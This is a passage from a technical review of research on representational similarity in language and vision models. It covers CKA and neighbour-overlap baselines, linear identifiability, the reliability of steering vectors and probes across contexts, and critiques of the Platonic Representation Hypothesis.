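Davari and colleagues also manipulated the score by training a network further, greatly increasing the CKA between its first and last layers while its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores between its layers form a picture of a Christmas tree. They acknowledge that ordinary training may never produce such extreme cases, but their advice to use several measures is sensible.

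### The null baseline

A similarity score means little without a null baseline, which is the score unrelated representations would get. For neighbour overlap, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline is k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of nearest neighbours compared for each input. With 1,001 inputs and k = 10, each input has 1,000 possible neighbours. Each of the second model's ten neighbours then has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the first model's ten, so the expected overlap is 1%.

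An overlap of 8% is eight times the baseline when the baseline is 1%, but with k = 100 the baseline is 10%, and the same overlap would be slightly worse than chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the overlap approaches 100% as k approaches the number of inputs, whatever the models are like. Overlap figures are therefore comparable only if k and the number of inputs are the same.

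CKA's baseline depends on the vectors themselves and rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by shuffling. They pair the first model's vector for each input with the second model's vector for a randomly chosen input, recompute the score, and repeat this, typically 200 times. The threshold τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. They then rescale the observed score s so that τ becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 1:

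calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If researchers report only the best match among many pairs of layers, they also have to pick the best match in every shuffle, because the best of many chance scores will be higher than a typical one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows the same procedure.

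Shuffling also corrects the score in the toy example. The triangle's three corners are equally far apart, so CKA with the line is 0.71 however the texts are assigned to them, and the calibrated score is therefore zero.

Beating the shuffled baseline shows only that two models' representations are related in some way. Suppose half the inputs are English and half Chinese. Any two models that separate the languages will easily beat the baseline, even if their representations have nothing else in common. Researchers can test for further similarity by shuffling only within each language. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't hold for grouped inputs unless the shuffles preserve the groups.

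### Rival explanations

Two models can agree well beyond chance for reasons that have little to do with a universal prior.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce agreement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Both models learned from the same documents | Train on corpora with no documents in common, and on corpora of different kinds |
| Shared architecture | The design favours certain arrangements whatever the data | Compare different designs, and include untrained networks |
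| Shared starting checkpoint | Both models inherited their structure from one base model | Use models whose developers pretrained them separately from different random parameters |
| Measurement artefacts | The measure gives high scores to unrelated representations | Shuffle the inputs, repeat the whole analysis on each shuffle, and use several measures |

How much the training data should differ depends on how universal the prior is claimed to be. If two models trained on separate halves of the same web scrape agree, the cause isn't that they memorised the same documents. But they may agree because of the statistics of web text, and a model trained on Chinese novels might not agree with one trained on English source code. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers, but not similar later ones.

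Bangachev and colleagues found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models agree more for common words than for rare ones. They suggest that a word's representation is less noisy when the training data contains more examples of it. This pattern doesn't help rule out shared data, because common words are common in almost any English corpus, so it should appear whether or not the models were trained on the same sentences.

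Architecture can have a large effect on similarity scores. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the scores for networks trained on three simple tasks clustered by network type. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier with a network trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored high on CKA in both comparisons, although their image filters looked drastically different. Agreement in early layers may therefore have little to do with learning, and an untrained network is a more demanding baseline than a shuffle. The training objective may also contribute to agreement, since Bangachev and colleagues cite evidence that models with similar objectives agree more. This is hard to control for in language models because nearly all of them learn to predict the next token.

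A shared checkpoint is the most serious problem, because two models fine-tuned from the same base can share even its accidental details. If two models' vectors match number by number without rotation, the models probably share a base. Checking whether they do requires knowing where the models came from, and Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training procedure is unknown.

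Preprocessing also affects the measurements. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the average vector and scaling every vector to the same length consistently increased agreement between models. Two studies that prepare their vectors differently may therefore report different scores for the same pair of models.

### What identical outputs guarantee

In a language model's last layer, some agreement follows from mathematics alone. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for models that compute probabilities in the following way:

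p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

Here x is the context, f(x) is the last layer's representation of it, and g(y) is a learned vector for the token y. Both vectors contain M numbers. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is a score for the token, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Most language models have this form.

Now suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities in every context. Pick any token y₀ as a reference. Dividing the probability of another token y by that of y₀ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms removes the exponentials:

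log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x)

The second model gives the same log-ratio, so:

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x)

If M is 1, these are ordinary numbers. Suppose g(y) − g(y₀) is 2 in the first model and 4 in the second. Then f(x) must be twice f′(x) in every context. For larger M, repeat the step with M different tokens y₁, …, y_M. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀), and L′ the same matrix for the second model. The M equations become one:

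Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

If L and L′ are invertible, multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives:

f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

A is invertible and doesn't depend on x, so one linear map converts the second model's last-layer representations into the first's for every possible text. For L and L′ to be invertible, there must be at least M + 1 tokens, and their difference vectors must not all lie in a smaller subspace. These conditions are easy to satisfy in practice. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has M = 768 and about 50,000 tokens.

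The result means that if a linear probe with weights w reads a concept from f(x), a probe with weights Aᵀw gives exactly the same readings from f′(x). It doesn't guarantee similar geometry, because A can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose three texts are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second is closest to the first. If the horizontal axis is stretched threefold, the second text moves to (3, 0) and the third becomes the closest. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have a CKA below 1 and different nearest neighbours for the same text.

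Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than the three earlier layers tested, as the theorem would suggest. But the four models share a basic design and their training data. They also don't give identical probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about them.

### When outputs are only close

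It would be natural to expect that models with nearly identical outputs have nearly linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this isn't guaranteed. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

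KL divergence weights each token by its probability, but the proof of linear identifiability relies on log-ratios between tokens, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two models continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" almost every time. One gives "Lyon" a chance of 1 in 100,000 and "banana" a chance of 1 in 10 million. The other swaps these two probabilities and is otherwise identical. Their KL divergence is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, even though their ratios of "Lyon" to "banana" differ by a factor of 10,000.

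Nielsen and colleagues use this gap to construct pairs of models. In each pair, every context points clearly towards one answer, but the answers and their contexts are arranged differently in the second model. They then lengthen the vectors g(y) without changing the representations f(x). Both models become more certain of the same answers, so their outputs converge. In one example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related and 0 when they are not, never exceeded 0.001.

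Similar loss is an even weaker condition. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token on average, so one model could be better at legal texts and another at chemistry, yet their losses could be equal. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that when each input in a dataset has one right answer, two models can get arbitrarily close to zero loss without having linearly related representations.

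The theorem proves that models with close outputs can have different representations, but not that this is common in large models. When the same image classifier was trained twice, the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two networks' representations was only 0.55. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close, and the pair shows only that networks with similar losses can have different representations. These networks also had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, far fewer than a language model uses. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

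Nielsen and colleagues do get a guarantee from a stricter measure of closeness. Their distance is based on how much the differences between two models' log-probabilities vary, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, which they measure from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for a model with M = 768, and even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart to meet that condition. All of these results concern the last layer. Extending them to earlier layers, where researchers do much of their probing and steering, is an open problem, so whether separately trained models agree there has to be tested experimentally.

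## Does a concept keep the same representation when the context changes?

Even within a single model, context changes a concept's vector substantially, and a conversation can reverse a probe's output for the same statement. Some directions still work over long stretches of text. This depends largely on whether the context also changes the model's answers.

### Concepts as fixed directions

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the view that concepts are fixed directions in activation space. Researchers rely on these directions staying fixed whenever they apply a probe or a steering vector to a new kind of text.

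Finding a direction that works for a concept on one kind of text is weak evidence that the concept has a fixed direction. A short enough section of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so even a strongly curved representation has a direction that works for similar inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) call this local linearity in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The linear representation hypothesis requires global linearity, in which one direction works everywhere, and only tests in unfamiliar contexts can distinguish the two.

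A concept may also have more than one direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions for the same concept in three model families and finds that the best direction for probing differs from the best one for steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering* reports a wider gap between the two uses. Two fine-tuning methods learned directions that steered models well but were hardly better than random directions as probes. On several tasks, even a random direction could steer a model if the steering strength varied with the context. A vector can therefore produce a behaviour without being the model's representation of it, so steering experiments give only indirect evidence about whether a representation stays the same across contexts.

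### Steering in new prompts and over long texts

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets, most of them about a behaviour or personality trait. They gave two chat models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations at the answer, once for the answer that showed the behaviour and once for the other. The steering vector was the average difference between the two. They then added this vector to the models' activations at various strengths and measured how far each model's preference shifted towards the answer that showed the behaviour.

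The effect varied widely even on new questions of the same kind. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. Part of the cause was trivial, in that some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they made the vectors.

They changed the context by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for a Llama 2 model and 0.69 for a Qwen 1.5 model. But this correlation only compares behaviours with one another, so it would stay the same if every vector lost half its effect. On average, steering was weaker with the new prompts. It also tended to transfer better between prompts that made the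 unsteered model behave similarly. This is a practical limitation, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

Later work explains some of this variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering on 36 datasets with the same Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two kinds of answer cleanly. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Vectors made from seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviour also pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed direction per concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also finds that success depends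 on the concept. Across 24 families of concepts, the effect of steering could be predicted from a measure of how closely a concept's representation aligns with the model's output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

Newer tests use much longer texts, and their results differ. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steers Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns of conversation. With the kind of vector Tan and colleagues used, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. In *VERS* (2026), a vector added at about 36 paragraph breaks in a long answer removed 99–100% of detected expressions of doubt, even at the fiftieth paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had little effect.

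The collapse over 20 turns doesn't prove that the direction changed its meaning. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a slight tendency to repeat could build up. A plain written instruction to express the concept also lost some of its effect, falling from 91% to 71%. A single answer, however long, probably changes the context less than 20 turns of conversation.

### When factual answers change sides

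Lampinen and colleagues used conversations to test more directly whether a direction keeps its meaning, mainly in the instruction-tuned, 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They fitted a factuality direction on questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with no earlier conversation in the prompt. For each test question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, the margin is 5. If the two scores swap, the margin is −5, and the probe now classifies the false answer as the factual one.

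A few lines of text were enough to reverse the margin. In the opening exchange, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples of false answers, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction for ethics, which Lampinen and colleagues fitted on yes/no ethics questions, reversed in the same way. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

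The probe may have learned only which answer the model was going to give. A chat model normally answers factually, so such a probe would look like a factuality probe until something made the model answer falsely. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality direction on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so it had to pick out the factual answer in both. They tested the ethics direction only on opposite day, without this correction, so the ethics result may show only a change in the expected answer.

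Lampinen and colleagues then tried the corrected factuality direction on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, which a different language model wrote, a chatbot begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The researchers put each conversation into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written the chatbot's replies, and tested the probe after each turn.

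On general science questions, the margin stayed roughly stable. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it turned negative. Gemma's answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

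Scoring the consciousness questions for accuracy assumes that the model has no experiences, which some people would dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal was just as clear for them.

Several variations suggest that the readings follow the role the model is playing. Gemma's own replies to the same user messages had a similar effect to the replayed ones. During an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth depending on which model was speaking. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings partway back. The readings changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion one.

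These reversals don't rule out fixed directions. By the end of the chakra conversation, particular statements had crossed to the other side of the direction, but general facts were still on the correct side. The direction might be a stable representation of what the current character holds to be true, rather than of truth itself. That would produce the pattern that Lampinen and colleagues found, because a character on opposite day says false things as a game, while the one in the chakra conversation seems to mean them.

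Their steering experiment is harder to reconcile with fixed directions. They fitted a second direction on the token before the answer. Adding it made "Yes" more likely in an empty context but "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. The effect didn't reverse after the consciousness conversation, so the evidence for a reversal comes from one conversation. The stability on general facts also depends partly on how the direction is found. With a technique that doesn't use labels, the probe often did worse than chance on general facts after a long conversation.

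### Rotation from layer to layer

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied how a factuality direction changes between a model's first layer and its last. In each layer, they computed this direction by subtracting the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones. They did this with a prompt that asked for honest answers and with one that told the model to lie, then compared the two directions by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

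In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions were almost parallel in the early layers, began to diverge around the ninth, and were nearly opposite in the later ones. So the model initially separated true from false in the same way under both prompts, and the instruction to lie took effect later. Rotation is not specific to lying, since a direction for left and right rotated similarly when the model had to describe a table from the point of view of someone sitting opposite.

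Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, which can be at most 2. The average was 1.45 for lying, 1.40 for the change of viewpoint, and 1.16 when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion. Since this measure picks the largest of many differences, it can be well above zero by chance. Yang and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the true and false labels, and found that the scores for lying and viewpoint were distinguishable from chance but the score for agreeing with the user was not (p = 0.63). Questions that the model reliably got wrong were supposed to be a control without rotation, but they scored 0.88, which was significantly more than chance. Yang and colleagues point out that true and false statements weren't clearly separated for these questions, so the direction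 between them means little.

Yang and colleagues also copied activations from the lying run into the honest run, one attention head at a time. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the model's answers, and copying their activations also produced rotation. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, rather than one causing the other.

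Early layers do not always keep the original reading. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the reversal was already present in the first layers where the probe could read factuality reliably. The two studies' results may differ because of their prompts. An instruction to lie asks for a different answer without changing the facts, whereas a long role-play can affect how the model processes the question. Both studies used instruction-tuned models, so neither can show how much of this behaviour comes from pretraining.

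### What sparse autoencoders assume about context

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone deciding in advance which concepts to look for. It approximates each activation vector x as Dz, where the columns of D are a fixed set of directions, called features, and z lists how strongly each one is active. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty R(z), which keeps most entries of z at zero.

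Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this procedure has a hidden prior. Minimising error plus penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable z under Bayes' rule, if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, and exponentiating a sum gives a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and T is the number of tokens. Each token has its own factor, so under this prior, the features active at one token carry no information about those at the next. In real text they carry a lot, because a passage about Harry Potter will probably still be about Harry Potter one word later. The prior also implies that the five-hundredth token needs no more features than the first.

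Lubana and colleagues found that activations in two pretrained models fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe them grew as the text went on. The vectors of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's vector. Some of that is automatic, since any 500 independent vectors in a 2,500-dimensional space account for 20% of a random vector on average. But the activations were much more structured than artificial data whose statistics did not change over time.

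A strong signal in the data can outweigh a wrong prior. Lubana and colleagues built an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders. It splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and penalises only the new part. It reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations about as well as the ordinary kind. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the ordinary features followed the misleading one. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, and the ordinary features mostly grouped them by word.

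This is a problem with the tool, and doesn't show that models lack stable concepts. The alternative method drops the assumption that features are independent over time, but it still uses one fixed set of directions for every token and assumes that each direction has a constant meaning. Lampinen and colleagues' results call that second assumption into question.

### How context moves a concept

Hu and colleagues study what context does to many concepts at once. They used 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears. They put 40 words into 100 Wikipedia passages each, and used larger sets of words in short prompts. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five others mentioned its category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated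 feelings, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word is the step from its vector in the neutral prompt to its vector in another:

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

Here r(w, τ) is the vector for word w in prompt τ, and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. If the prompt about feelings shifted every word's representation by the same vector, that vector would completely describe the prompt's effect.

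A concept's representation shifts when the context changes, as Hu and colleagues found for about 1,000 words. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less than others (rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32). Concrete words, such as "carpet", tended to move in directions closer to the average than abstract words, such as "belief", did (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, but they appeared in all four models that the researchers examined in detail.

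The first principal component, the direction along which the displacements vary most, accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that no single direction dominates. But the calculation first subtracts the average displacement, so it leaves out any movement the words share. Suppose four words move by (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). These displacements are almost identical, but after the average, (10, 0, 0), is subtracted, the first component accounts for only half of the variance.

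Another of their measures, the mean squared angle between a displacement and the average direction, includes the shared part. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be about 90 degrees apart. At the measured angles, roughly 40% to 60% of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction. Context therefore moves words partly in a shared direction and partly in directions specific to each word, and a single steering vector captures only the shared part.

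The word-specific part has a pattern that recurs in other models. Hu and colleagues used displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to help predict displacements in a Llama, a Ministral and a Gemma model. They set aside 20% of the words for testing and predicted how each would move in the target model:

predicted φ′(w) = Σ sⱼφ′(wⱼ) / Σ |sⱼ|, summed over the other 80% of words wⱼ

The φ′(wⱼ) are displacements in the target model, and sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of w and wⱼ in Qwen. Suppose the displacement of "justice" in Qwen has a similarity of 0.8 with that of "freedom" and 0.2 with that of "hammer". If "freedom" moves by (4, 0) in Llama and "hammer" by (0, 5), the predicted displacement of "justice" in Llama is 0.8 × (4, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (3.2, 1). The prediction takes only the similarities from Qwen, not the displacement vectors themselves.

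These predictions were consistently better than predictions with shuffled weights or random vectors, which were close to useless. They were still better after Hu and colleagues subtracted the average displacement, so the method predicts some of what is specific to each word. But these baselines are easy to beat. Words with similar meanings probably move alike in any model, so weights from simple word vectors such as Word2Vec might have predicted the displacements nearly as well. The models could also have similar displacements because they have similar positions. If a prompt shrank every vector by 10%, each displacement would point opposite to the word's original vector and be a tenth as long, so any two models with similar positions would also have similar displacements.

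### Does agreement grow with capability?

Hu and colleagues also report that displacements are more similar across more capable models. They used CKA to compare the displacements in 16 models with those in Qwen2.5-32B. A model's CKA with Qwen had a correlation of r = 0.78 with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.31.

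Five of the 16 models are smaller Qwen2.5 models, which could create a misleading trend. Within this family, larger models have higher MMLU scores and may also resemble the 32-billion-parameter model more closely because of their size and shared training data. If family resemblance raised all five models' similarity to the 32-billion-parameter model equally, it would add noise to the correlation without creating it, because the five average 65.6% on MMLU, close to the other eleven's 64.7%.

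The other models aren't independent either. Of the seven models that score above 70%, two are Qwen models and four are Mistral models, three of which Mistral made by compressing a larger one. Three of the five weakest models date from 2023 and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The amount of training data could therefore explain part of the trend, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate capability from data quality.

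The 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.46 to 0.92 if all 16 models were independent, but about −0.33 to 0.98 if they carried only as much information as five independent models, one for each family. The correct interval is somewhere between these two, so the correlation is suggestive at best. A better test would leave out the Qwen models and repeat the comparison with a reference model from another family.

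### Positions, directions or relations?

A concept's position clearly changes with context, and its direction stays the same only over a limited range of contexts. Hu and colleagues propose that the relations among concepts stay the same. As evidence, they report that word similarities match closely across models, with a CKA above 0.7 across most layers for most pairs of models. The match is weaker when they scramble the contexts, and also when they compare language models with simple word vectors.

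But these comparisons are between two models given the same contexts, so they are evidence of convergence. Testing invariance requires comparing a concept's representations in two contexts within the same model.

The displacements suggest that the relations between words do change to some extent. Moving every word by the same vector would preserve the distances between words, but moving them by different vectors generally changes those distances, unless the movements together amount to something like a rotation. How much the relations change depends on how large the word-specific movements are compared with the distances between words. Researchers could measure this by computing CKA between one model's representations of the same words in the neutral prompt and in the prompt about feelings. Without that measurement, Hu and colleagues' results are better evidence that models respond to context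 in similar ways than that anything inside a model stays fixed.

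## Do separately trained models arrive at the same geometry?

Separately trained models agree on which inputs are similar far more than they would by chance, but nobody has shown that they are approaching a single geometry. Most of the research compares image models with language models, which agree on broad categories but much less on detail. Language models agree with one another more closely, but the models compared often share training data and design.

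### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that a network trained on images and one trained on text learn about the same world from different records of it, just as a photograph of a lighthouse and a sentence describing it record the same scene. They expect the networks' representations to approach one statistical model of the events behind those records as the networks grow and learn from more varied data. They call this endpoint the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who know real objects only from shadows on a cave wall.

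"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data, grouped by how many of a set of visual tasks each could solve. Models in the stronger groups had representations more similar to one another than models in the weaker groups did.

Huh and colleagues tested the bolder claim that vision models and language models arrive at a similar geometry. They ran images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. For a photo of a lighthouse, the overlap is high if most of the ten closest images have captions that are among the ten closest to the lighthouse's caption. The better a language model predicted text, the more it overlapped with the vision models, including those that had never trained on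 text. The highest overlap was only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten, though unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

Some disagreement between image and text models is unavoidable, because a caption can't convey everything about what an eclipse looks like and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. However, alignment increased when the captions described the images in more detail.

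### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence, one of which is the number of tasks a model has to perform. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on fur, but fur is not enough if it also has to tell cats from dogs and kitchens from gardens. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all of them. Predicting the next token across the whole internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.

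Model capacity may also explain why representations converge. If there is a best representation, small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead. Larger networks are more likely to learn it, even if their designs differ. This explanation holds only if different training objectives have roughly the same best representation.

The remaining cause is a bias towards simplicity. A huge network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and this tendency may get stronger with size. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that perfect convergence can occur in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix, but that most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss don't have it. Low loss therefore can't explain convergence by itself, and something about training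 has to select the solutions that match.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. They consider a contrastive learner, a network that learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the dot product of two representations becomes:

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, and P(a) and P(b) measure how common each is. Suppose lighthouses appear in 1% of scenes and gulls in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.1% instead, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities are the same for images and captions, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same dot products and therefore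 the same distances.

Real images and captions don't match one to one. Bangachev and colleagues also object that a table of co-occurrences among billions of items would have to fit into vectors of a few thousand numbers, and they know of no evidence that it does. They add that many contrastive models adjust a scaling parameter during training, which changes the solution. It is also unclear how the result applies to language models, which learn to predict tokens.

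### How width and depth inflate the scores

Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence in February 2026 by showing that CKA rises with the size of the models even if their representations are unrelated. To see why, suppose two models' vectors for n inputs consist of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each vector has d of them. Linear CKA has an equivalent form in terms of covariances:

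CKA = ‖C_XY‖² / (‖C_XX‖ × ‖C_YY‖)

C_XY is the table of covariances between each coordinate of the first model's vectors and each coordinate of the second's, and ‖C_XY‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The true covariances are all zero, but in a sample of n inputs each measured covariance differs slightly from zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The table has d² entries, so the numerator averages d²/(n − 1).

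C_XX contains the first model's covariances with itself. Its d diagonal entries are close to 1, and the others are small errors of the same kind as before, so its squares add up to about d + d²/(n − 1). The same holds for C_YY. The fraction is therefore roughly:

chance CKA ≈ r / (1 + r), where r = d/(n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, random vectors with 768 dimensions score about 0.43, and those with 4,096 dimensions score about 0.80. A real model's activations are correlated with one another, so they behave like vectors with fewer dimensions and have a lower chance level, though it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of neighbour overlap, however, depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of inputs (n), so it doesn't change with width.

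The correlation between width and CKA may partly reflect a real increase in alignment. Bangachev and colleagues find that feature directions overlap less in wider models, which should let these models represent the same features with less interference.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all pairs and report the best match. A single roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers. If chance scores vary around a mean μ with a spread of σ, the probability that one pair exceeds μ + t is at most about exp(−t²/2σ²), and the probability that any of M pairs does is at most M times that. This bound becomes small only once t is larger than σ√(2 log M), so the highest chance score can grow with the number of pairs, though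 slowly. The growth is slower still because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Deeper models are usually wider too, in which case width and depth both raise the score.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with their shuffled baseline. They apply each shuffle to all of one model's layers, then pick the best-matching pair of layers again. If they calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest result, some of the inflation would remain.

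They repeated the image–text comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors fits another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar result, provided the video models were large.

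The distances between neighbours didn't match across models. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Suppose a photo of a beagle is at distance 1 from a photo of a spaniel and 2 from a photo of a wolf in one model, and at distances 1 and 10 in another. The spaniel is the nearer neighbour in both models, but the wolf is five times as far away in the second.

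Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which states that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not necessarily on distances or overall layout. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. The result weakens the case for global convergence but does not show that there is none, since the correlation is 0.45 rather than zero.

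### Larger evaluation sets

In April 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave* by Koepke and colleagues questioned the agreement on neighbours too. With only 1,024 images to choose from, a photo's ten nearest neighbours aren't very near. A car's closest match might be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

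They measured how often a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, chose the same neighbours as the collection grew:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 image–text pairs | 15 million image–text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the overlap expected by chance, which is less than 0.000001 here, but two identical representations would score 1 at any collection size. The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the collection to cover 1% of the items each time. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues describe is therefore agreement about broad groups of similar items.

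Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, which served as a control, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't eliminate agreement.

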